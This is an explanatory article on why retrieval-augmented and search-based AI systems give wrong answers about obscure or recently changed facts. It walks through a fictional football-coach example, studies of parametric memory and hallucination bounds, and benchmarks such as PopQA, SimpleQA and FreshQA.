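# Why retrieval-augmented systems fail on obscure, rapidly changing facts

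## How a search-based answer is produced, and what makes a fact obscure or unstable

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents that match the question and gives both to the model, which then generates an answer. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this works even with a model that was not trained to use retrieval. A search-augmented model issues its own web searches, often several in a row. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as answers that are better grounded in sources and more up to date.

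Retrieval-augmented (RAG) systems still fail unusually often on questions about things that few people write about and questions whose answer has recently changed. Retrieving documents does not guarantee a correct answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search in several rounds, points out that the passages may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, or may conflict with one another, and that an error in one round can carry into the next.

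### One question, stage by stage

Suppose Kelderby Town, a fictional second-division football club, dismisses its coach, Martin Oakes, in early November 2026 and appoints Anna Lindqvist a week later. In December, someone asks a chatbot who coaches Kelderby Town.

Without search, the model has only its parametric memory, which is whatever it can state from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. That memory stops at the training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, that model's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, so its weights cannot contain Lindqvist's appointment, though they may well contain Oakes.

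The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. *Dated Data* (2024) adds that the effective cutoff can differ between sources of text, and gives the hypothetical example of someone taking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

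In most current products, the model itself triggers the search, and it can fail to do so. OpenAI tells developers that a model will typically search when a prompt asks for something beyond its training cutoff. According to Anthropic's more specific *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches for information such as current prices, recent events, and facts about particular people or organisations that might have changed, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. The Kelderby question should therefore trigger a search. But nothing in the model's weights marks Oakes as out of date, so the only possible signals that a search is worthwhile are the question's wording and, if the system supplies it, today's date.

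Next the model writes a query. "Kelderby Town new coach November 2026" and "Martin Oakes Kelderby Town" are both reasonable, but they will return rather different pages.

The retriever, which ranks documents against the query, works in one of two ways or a mixture of both. A word-matching retriever looks for documents that contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. A common weight is log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. If "Kelderby" occurs on 200 pages out of ten million and "coach" on half a million, then with natural logarithms "Kelderby" has a weight of 10.8 and "coach" 3.0, so pages about the club rank above pages about coaching.

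A vector retriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. The network is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. The retriever then ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, often measured by the cosine of the angle between them. It can therefore match a page about the club's "new manager" to a query containing "coach", which plain word matching cannot do.

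Experimenters often build vector search over a fixed collection. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) split the August 2025 English Wikipedia into 100-word segments, encoded them all, and returned three per search, giving the model about 300 words each time. It also used a deliberately outdated version built from a September 2018 copy. Even a skillful search of that copy could not find who was appointed coach of a team in 2026.

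A web search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address, a snippet (a short piece of text from the page) and often a date. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,409 test questions for RAG systems, reproduces one such result, a Forbes article on the history of ChatGPT. Its address contains the date 19 May 2023, but its last-modified field gives 18 January 2024. The date Anthropic supplies with each result is also the date of the last update. An old profile of Kelderby Town that still lists Oakes as coach could therefore carry last week's date because someone corrected a photo caption.

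The model can now answer from the snippets or open the pages. OpenAI gives its reasoning models three actions (search, open a page, find text within a page), but they do not have to open a page before answering. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, call an episode "snippet-only" when the model opens no page and "integrated" when it cites a page that it opened. In a real snippet-only example from 8 August 2026, they asked a deployed model whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search with Chriss's name in the query, received 18 results, opened none of them, and wrongly confirmed the claim with a link to PayPal's own site.

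When a system opens a page, it may read a stored copy instead of fetching the current version. OpenAI lets developers restrict search to cached or indexed content, so a system could read a September copy of the Kelderby staff page rather than the live one.

A model can use retrieved text only if it reaches the context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The window for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 1,050,000 tokens, though OpenAI caps it at 128,000 for web search. Either is large enough for a question about a football coach. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude can write and run code that filters results before they reach the window, and a bad filter could remove the line containing the answer.

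The model then generates its answer from both the text in its context window and its weights. These may disagree, which Augenstein (2025) calls a context-memory conflict in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Two retrieved pages may also disagree with each other (an inter-context conflict). If the evidence looks thin, the model can search again or decline to answer.

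The last step is the citation. Anthropic's citations include a page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. OpenAI provides a list of every address the model consulted and a separate, usually shorter list of those the answer cites. A reader who sees only the links cannot tell whether the model opened the pages or saw only their snippets.

### Obscurity and instability

The Kelderby question is hard for two separate reasons. Obscurity is a matter of how little people have written about a thing. Instability is a matter of how often the true answer changes. Football alone supplies all four combinations:

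| | Stable answer | Changing answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular subject** | Who won the men's World Cup in 1966? | Who coaches Real Madrid? |
| **Obscure subject** | Who designed Kelderby Town's main stand? | Who coaches Kelderby Town? |

A page from 1998 is good enough to identify the architect of the stand, but the search has to find it. When Real Madrid appoints a coach, hundreds of pages give the new name within the hour, but far more old pages give a predecessor's. Kelderby has both problems, because there may be only one club announcement and one local newspaper report, against several seasons of match reports that mention Oakes.

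Researchers have no agreed way to measure obscurity. The usual stand-in, as *LMEnt* (2025) notes, is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views don't measure how often a subject appears in the text a model learns from, but where that text is public, researchers can count mentions instead. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) does this for 2,000 entities across the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training data behind the OLMo models. The researchers first had to filter out ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, which also matches the pronoun. They also asked the models to score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, to choose between two entities. Page views and mention counts largely agree across the full range from famous to unknown entities, but they hardly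 agree among the rarest, which are the ones researchers studying obscurity most need to rank.

Other measures are based on connections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, count how many facts in a large verified collection have a given entity as their answer. Paris scores highly because many people were born there and many organisations are headquartered there. *LMEnt* proposes counting the passages in which the subject and the answer occur together. This measure describes the whole fact rather than just its subject, which matters because a famous person may have attended an obscure primary school.

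Yang and colleagues sort questions into four classes by how quickly their answers change, and label popularity separately. Answers to real-time questions, such as Costco's share price, change over seconds. Answers to fast-changing questions change no more than daily, those to slow-changing questions no more than yearly, and those to static questions never. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) use a finer scale of twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never", based on how long the current answer should last. They also consider whether that expected time is itself steady. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games and not at all between them, so they call the question non-stationary. The question of who coaches a football club is probably non-stationary too, because a run of defeats makes a change more likely.

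The expected lifetime of an answer gives a rough idea of the risk of relying on parametric memory. Suppose that coaches at Kelderby's level last 18 months on average and leave at a constant rate. The probability that an answer correct at the cutoff is out of date *t* months later is then 1 − e^(−*t*/18). After seven months, about the gap between 30 April and early December, the probability is 32%. For an office whose holders last five years on average, it is 11%. A fact that changes only once in a decade can still produce a wrong answer if that change came after the cutoff.

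*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how unstable a fact is by counting the edits to its subject and relation in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It treats facts that vary with the viewpoint, which it calls disputable, as a separate kind. The method takes little effort and uses real changes, but it probably confuses obscurity with stability. Volunteers update Real Madrid's entry at once, but Kelderby's may go unedited through three coaches, and the count would then make the name of its coach look like a fact that never changes.

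### Four kinds of wrong answer

People call nearly every error by a language model a hallucination, but the word has several meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if true, and many later authors use it for anything false about the world. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is correct in general question answering but may count as a hallucination in summarisation.

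For the Kelderby question it is more useful to separate four outcomes.

If the chatbot answers "Martin Oakes", the answer is stale because it was true until November. Stale answers are comparatively easy to detect if someone has recorded both the old and new values, as Walters and colleagues did for each of their test facts.

It might instead answer "Joseph Amadi", who coaches Kelderby Town's women's team. This correctly answers a slightly different question. Using the wrong season or a club with a similar name would produce the same kind of error. Yang and colleagues tell their graders to mark an answer incorrect if its category, place or time window differs significantly from the one in the question, and they deliberately include entities with similar names in their database.

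A third reply gives the right coach but adds that Lindqvist has signed until June 2029. No source gives the length of the contract, so the date is a fabricated specific, meaning a precise detail that has no support, even if it happens to be correct.

Finally, the chatbot may answer "Anna Lindqvist" and link to a page of club history that stops in 2019. The page exists and the answer is true, but the page does not support it. Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only when the cited page contradicts the answer, so they would count an old staff list that names Oakes but not the club history.

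These errors can occur together, and one can hide another. The PayPal answer and the article it linked to were both out of date, so the article would have appeared to confirm the answer to a reader who checked the citation.

A correct answer doesn't show that retrieval worked, either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) distinguishes a factual hallucination, where the answer is wrong, from a grounding violation, where the system's documents don't support the answer, whether or not it is correct. The paper attributes most grounding violations to "parametric leakage", in which the answer comes from the model's weights instead of the retrieved text. For example, a model may correctly name Kelderby's county from memory when none of the retrieved pages mention it, and an accuracy score will count that as a success. The same leakage produces the answer "Martin Oakes" to the question about the coach.

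## What a model remembers about rarely mentioned things

A chatbot relies on its parametric memory, the information stored in its weights, even when it searches. This memory affects whether the model searches, which names it puts in the query, and what it relies on when the pages don't help. The weights hold less information about obscure subjects. Researchers mostly test facts that stay the same, so almost all the evidence on this concerns obscurity rather than change.

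### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to compare a model's answers with its training text. For each trivia question, they counted the "relevant documents", the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. If the question is where the poet Dante was born, a document counts if it mentions both Dante and Florence.

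Accuracy rises steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents per question, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

Questions about obscure things do not seem to be inherently harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models that were given the right paragraph. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many documents to delete, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model already got most of them wrong. The second model trained on 30% less text,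 which may explain a little of the drop, but the recall very probably comes from the relevant documents.

The count is rough, because only a third of the 300 relevant documents the team read contained enough to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore contain only three or four real statements of the fact, which could be why models seem to learn more slowly from natural text than from planted facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of small models a known number of times. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, steeply up to about 300 exposures and then more slowly until it levelled off around 1,000. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, but a fact that appears five times is still near the bottom of any such curve.

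Varied wording matters as well as repetition. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a small, already trained model a new fact by repeating one sentence. The model could learn to recite the fact but not apply it or combine it with another, and eight times as much training did not change this. Training on 24 varied examples narrowed the gap between reciting the fact and using it. We can only guess whether the same holds when a model first learns from the web, but obscure facts often appear there in a single wording that sites copy from each other.

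In 2022, larger models looked unlikely to fix this. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10^18 parameters, several million times the size of BLOOM-176B. More text didn't look promising either. Five large training collections tended to cover the same questions well or badly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so collecting more web text would mostly add documents about things that were already well covered.

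### The bound from facts seen once

These curves describe particular models, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate that applies however the model works internally. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

The argument is about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that no one could infer from a pattern. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can work it out. The argument uses a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. In a random sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose that 20 of the 100 birthday statements in a training text concern people whose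 birthdays it gives only once. Then about one in five further statements of the same kind would concern someone whose birthday the text never gave.

A base model has been trained only to predict text and has not yet been turned into an assistant. It learns to state people's birthdays as often as its training text does, including for people whose birthdays it never saw. It can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

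A model can get the once-mentioned facts right, and an ideal learner would memorise all of them. Their number matters only because it indicates how many other facts the text left out.

Calibration rules out avoiding the guess by answering "I don't know" every time. It is measured here over all the answers to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold (for birthdays, 1/364). The difference between the total probability the model assigns to these answers and their total probability in real text is called δ, which is zero for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues show that training for prediction pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions. A model that always declines has a large δ whenever real text usually gives an answer.

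Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the share of them whose question has an answer exactly once in the training text, and *E* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only one million statements, the third term grows to 11.8% and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With ten thousand, the formula gives no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which shows that in the first case some calibrated model could get its error rate down to about 20.1%. For a large text, the lowest error rate any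 calibrated model can achieve is therefore close to the once-seen share.

The theorem assumes that:

- the training text contains no false statements;
- each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others;
- there is only one way to write that answer;
- users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text does.

Errors in the text or more varied wording would probably make matters worse. Dropping the independence assumption can help the model, because many obscure facts follow a partial pattern. For example, a surname like Lindqvist is a clue to nationality, and a model that picks up such clues can do better than the bound. Kalai and Vempala's original version also assumes, roughly, that no unseen statement is far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the bound becomes empty once the training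 text is large enough.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that the world doesn't change, so their result covers only obscurity. Even if Martin Oakes appeared in a thousand match reports, the chatbot would still give the wrong name in December.

The number of facts that appear only once in real training text is unclear. Kalai and Vempala expect it to be large, partly because developers remove duplicate pages and partly because the share of items seen only once often stays the same as a collection with a long tail grows. For instance, the minutes of a public meeting may record facts that appear nowhere else.

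Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relation experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found the expected link between hallucination, calibration and the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The strength of the link varied so much between models and datasets that they drew only qualitative conclusions. If 20% of facts appear only once, that does not mean the error rate will be 20%.

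The bound limits a chatbot that searches less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to base models, and later training can make a model less calibrated and more willing to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the idea that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions, since a model can abstain (though tests that reward guessing discourage it). The once-seen share also doesn't limit a model that can open Kelderby Town's website, because the theorem counts only the training examples. Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database of facts.

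The bound also doesn't explain errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of academic references. A paper's title usually appears on its author's website, in several indexes and in other papers, so a model should have many chances to learn it. Yet invented references are among language models' most notorious errors. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the models may be too small to hold all their training data.

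Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide some evidence for this. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked nearly 9,000 references against scholarly databases. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for how well its details matched a real publication. For 16 models of known size, the average score follows

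quality = σ(*a* log₁₀ *P* + *b* log₁₀ *S* + *c*)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and for 74% to 94% within a single family of models. On the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.22 to the score in most families, while a tenfold increase in publications adds about 0.08.

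Smith and colleagues propose that a model has more facts to store than separate places to put them, so the facts overlap and interfere. In their account, repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and extra parameters reduce the interference. They present this as one explanation that fits the data. A simpler effect may also contribute, since a model asked to name ten publications has far fewer correct answers available in a field with fewer than 50 than in one with millions.

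### Stored but not recalled

A model can answer wrongly because the fact isn't in its weights, or because the fact is there but the question didn't elicit it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* using WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. They asked 13 models each question eight times, both with and without "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate text before its answer.

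Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. To test whether a model has *encoded* the fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then completes the sentence or answers a question placed at the end of the passage. If more than half of its gradable responses to either task are right, the fact counts as encoded. The researchers switch thinking off for this test so that the model can't reason its way to the answer.

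A fact counts as *known* only if the model gets more than half of its responses right on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the item that comes later in the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ask the reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and the other frontier models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11% or 12% with thinking.

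Obscurity affects recall much more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

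Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model both encodes and directly recalls, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Encoding the rare facts as fully as the popular ones, without improving recall, would raise the 60% only to 63%.

In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. None of the questions needs several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts already in its weights.

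Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four, including reverse questions, which models find harder. GPT-5 still missed about one in six of its encoded facts when the questions ran in the same direction as the article, recalling 82.9% of them, compared with 74% in reverse. A 100-word passage could also help a model guess an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the passage, but a few lucky guesses were probably still counted as encoded.

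Smaller models fail mainly because they haven't stored the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor could work out fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while failures of recall became more common. BLOOM's trouble with rare questions in 2022 may well have come mostly from missing knowledge. The newer results come from different questions, so they don't strictly refute the estimate of 10^18 parameters. Still, no laboratory has built a model anywhere near that size, and current models have already stored most of what WikiProfile asks about.

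WikiProfile tests only mildly obscure facts. They all come from Wikipedia pages, and developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in their training text. If Kelderby Town had a page that named the architect of its main stand, the benchmark could include that fact. It could not include who owns a village café that has no page, and the results give no evidence that a model has encoded this. The benchmark also excludes facts that might change, so it would leave out the name of Kelderby's coach even if the club became famous.

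### Which measure of popularity predicts recall

Calderon and colleagues use page views to decide which facts are rare, but *LMEnt* reports that accuracy more closely tracks how often a fact's subject and answer occur together in the training text. Its 12 small models, with up to one billion parameters, learned from a copy of English Wikipedia in which software had labelled the mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The researchers tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. The largest models correctly answered about 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often occur together, but only 7.4% of all the questions. Joint occurrences also tracked accuracy more closely than counts of the subject or the answer alone. Both results held for models trained on text beyond Wikipedia.

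Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents mentioning the subject or the number mentioning the answer. These counts seem to predict accuracy on other questions only because famous things are mentioned alongside everything else more often.

Joint counts still leave a lot unexplained. As training went on, one *LMEnt* model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared between one and ten times in its training data, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. For frequent facts, accuracy was higher when the text had named both things outright instead of writing "he" or "the team". That can't explain which rare facts a model learns, because the text nearly always named both things when it stated a rare fact. Within the small range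 of sizes tested, larger models did better on facts that occurred in at least 100 passages, but little better on the rest.

A model's accuracy also depends on which name the question uses for an entity. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often an entity appears in training text under any name and how often it appears under the name used in the question. Accuracy rises with both counts, though in Pythia-12B, one of the models tested, it follows the total more closely. If Kelderby Town has a nickname that only its supporters use, a question with that nickname is probably a little harder for the model than one with the official name.

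Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can count mentions this way for GPT or Claude, because the training text isn't public. One alternative is to ask the model to choose between pairs of entities, then turn its choices into a ranking. When Mozafari and colleagues did this with the larger OLMo model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions in the training text, compared with 0.76 for page views. Among the 200 rarest entities of each type, the correlation was 0.31 for the ranking and 0.10 for page views. Correlations tend to shrink when everything in a group is similarly rare, but that affects both measures. The smaller model, with seven billion parameters, did slightly worse than page views overall (0.74) but better among the rarest entities (0.28).

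So the weights hold some record of how often the training text mentioned even very rare things. But a correlation of 0.31 is weak, and Mozafari and colleagues didn't test whether an entity's place in the ranking predicts correct answers about it. Faint familiarity with an entity is also one suspected cause of invented details.

The recall tests so far all rely on questions that somebody thought to ask. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead ask models to list every fact they know about each of 10,000 entities. They then check how many of the statements are supported by the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents, and how much of the information in those sources the model produced. This can reveal knowledge that prepared questions would miss. But every entity in the main set needs a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, which again excludes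 the most obscure things. The reference material is also incomplete. In a sample of 100 entities, 20 documents contained only 55% of the information in 50, so a true statement about a little-known subject can count against the model if its supporting document wasn't among the 20.

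## Tests of obscure and changing facts

Researchers usually test obscure facts and changing facts separately. Tests of obscurity mostly use facts that stay the same, so that the answers remain valid, while tests of change mostly ask about famous subjects or events in the news. A system could therefore do well on both kinds of test and still get facts wrong that are both obscure and changing, such as who coaches Kelderby Town.

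### Grading questions by popularity

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA because the subjects in existing question sets were mostly famous. They sampled about 14,000 Wikidata facts of 16 kinds, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Each fact links a subject to an answer, and a template for that kind of fact turns the subject into a question. If Wikidata lists several answers, any of them counts as correct. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

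Without retrieval, the strongest version of GPT-3 tested answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 25% and 16%. A larger model therefore helped mainly with popular subjects. Even the low scores include some guesses, since a model that always answers "red" to questions about colour will sometimes be right.

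Mallen and colleagues then gave each model one paragraph from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-3's accuracy rose by seven points when a vector retriever chose the paragraph. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a version of GPT-Neo with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it. But retrieval sometimes made the large models worse on popular subjects, because misleading paragraphs caused errors on questions they had answered correctly without retrieval.

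This led to a rule called adaptive retrieval, in which the system looks up the subject's page views and retrieves only if they fall below a threshold. The rule improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. It needs only the question, so the system can apply it before generating anything.

The rule suits stable facts but would work poorly for changing ones. Real Madrid's page views are far above any sensible threshold, so the system would name the club's coach from memory, even if that memory was out of date. PopQA is unlikely to expose this problem because its questions cover facts such as a film's director, which don't change. A threshold chosen for GPT-3 would also be wrong for current models, which recall far more about little-viewed pages.

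### Choosing questions for difficulty

Several later tests select questions that are hard for models, without grading them by popularity. For SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used GPT-4's responses to find questions it had trouble answering. The set has 4,326 questions, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Each question has a single short answer that should be beyond dispute, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

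Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key, redundant questions and an uneven mix of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 questions to create *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on this version with an F1 score of 55.6 out of 100. F1 combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

SimpleQA probably contains many obscure facts, but GPT-4 can fail a question for other reasons. SimpleQA is also a poor test of search, because a model may answer from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) cites a model that scored 62.5% on SimpleQA without internet access. If the same model scored 90% with search, more than two-thirds of its correct answers could have come from memory.

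*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, is a harder test of memory that penalises wrong answers. Software generated its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering. A typical answer is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so recent changes hardly affect the scores.

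Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of times the model declines. The two main scores are

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not fully correct. Because it leaves out correct answers, it is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

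At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, against 58% of Haiku's. Haiku looks far more reliable by the published rate because it declined to answer much more often, but users had no better reason to believe the answers it did give.

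Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses popularity, but to adjust scores. Its software picks random entities from a database of linked facts, favouring less common types such as paintings. It then prompts the model to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Because the questions are new each time, a model is less likely to have memorised the test.

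They estimate popularity from seven statistics, including page views, the number of linked entities and the length of the Wikipedia article. Each question then receives a difficulty between 0 and 1:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*Q* − *P*)))

Here *Q* is the average difficulty of the three facts, *P* is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α controls how sharply the difficulty rises. If α were 5 and *Q* were 0.7, an entity with a popularity of 0.2 would give a difficulty of 0.92, while one with a popularity of 0.9 would give 0.27. Robertson and colleagues set some of the weights from the scores of earlier replies, so a question may be rated difficult partly because models have already done badly on it. This makes the adjusted accuracy a fairer comparison between models but weaker evidence that obscurity causes errors.

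The test distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In one, the overview as a whole doesn't match the subject, as if the model had described another person. In the other, the overview matches but gets some of the three facts wrong. A reply earns one point for each correct fact, and a refusal also earns one point.

All these tests assume one correct account of each fact, but little-read sources often disagree. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements among web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. A language model compared documents that shared a topic or a name and marked the pairs that contradicted each other. Software then searched for independent support for both accounts, and human reviewers checked the results. This process kept 1,094 of 8,254 candidate questions. One is about Mother Teresa's reported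 date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

Kimi-K3, the best of 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%. The smallest models failed on more than 70%. Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each account. Models were more likely to recall a fact at all when more documents supported the more common account, and more likely to recall both accounts when more documents supported the less common one.

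Mother Teresa isn't obscure, although the second date is, and at most one of the dates can be right. A model that gives only the true date gets the same mark as one that gives only the false date, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's answers are false. The test measures whether a model recalls that sources disagree, which could help it recognise a conflict between retrieved pages.

### Keeping up with a changing world

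Questions about changing facts are easy to write but hard to maintain, because someone has to notice when an answer changes, find the new one and correct the answer key. The main tests handle this work in different ways.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers they promised to update regularly. Some answers never change, some change over several years and some typically change within a year. Other questions rest on a false premise. Graders can mark only the main answer or also penalise false statements elsewhere in the reply, such as an invented end date for a contract.

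Every week, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, replaced the questions with new ones taken from news quizzes. Zhang and colleagues estimate an average of about ten questions per release, and Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, put the total at 2,340. When the retrieved documents didn't contain enough information, GPT-3 tended to return an outdated answer instead of declining to answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* that the weekly updates have since stopped because of the cost of preparing questions by hand.

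Kim and colleagues propose automating the work with a database that stores start and end dates for every fact. A row might hold a club, a role, a name and the two dates. The club and role determine one name at any given time, so software can turn the row into a question and look up the answer. The current coach is the person whose row has no end date. When someone closes Oakes's row and adds one for Lindqvist, every related question gets a new answer.

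The dates also allow a stricter check, of whether a model supports its answer with the right date. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models gave a correct answer but supported it with a wrong date in an average of 21.7% of cases. But an automatic answer key is only as current as its database, so it is probably least reliable for entries that few people update, such as Kelderby Town's.

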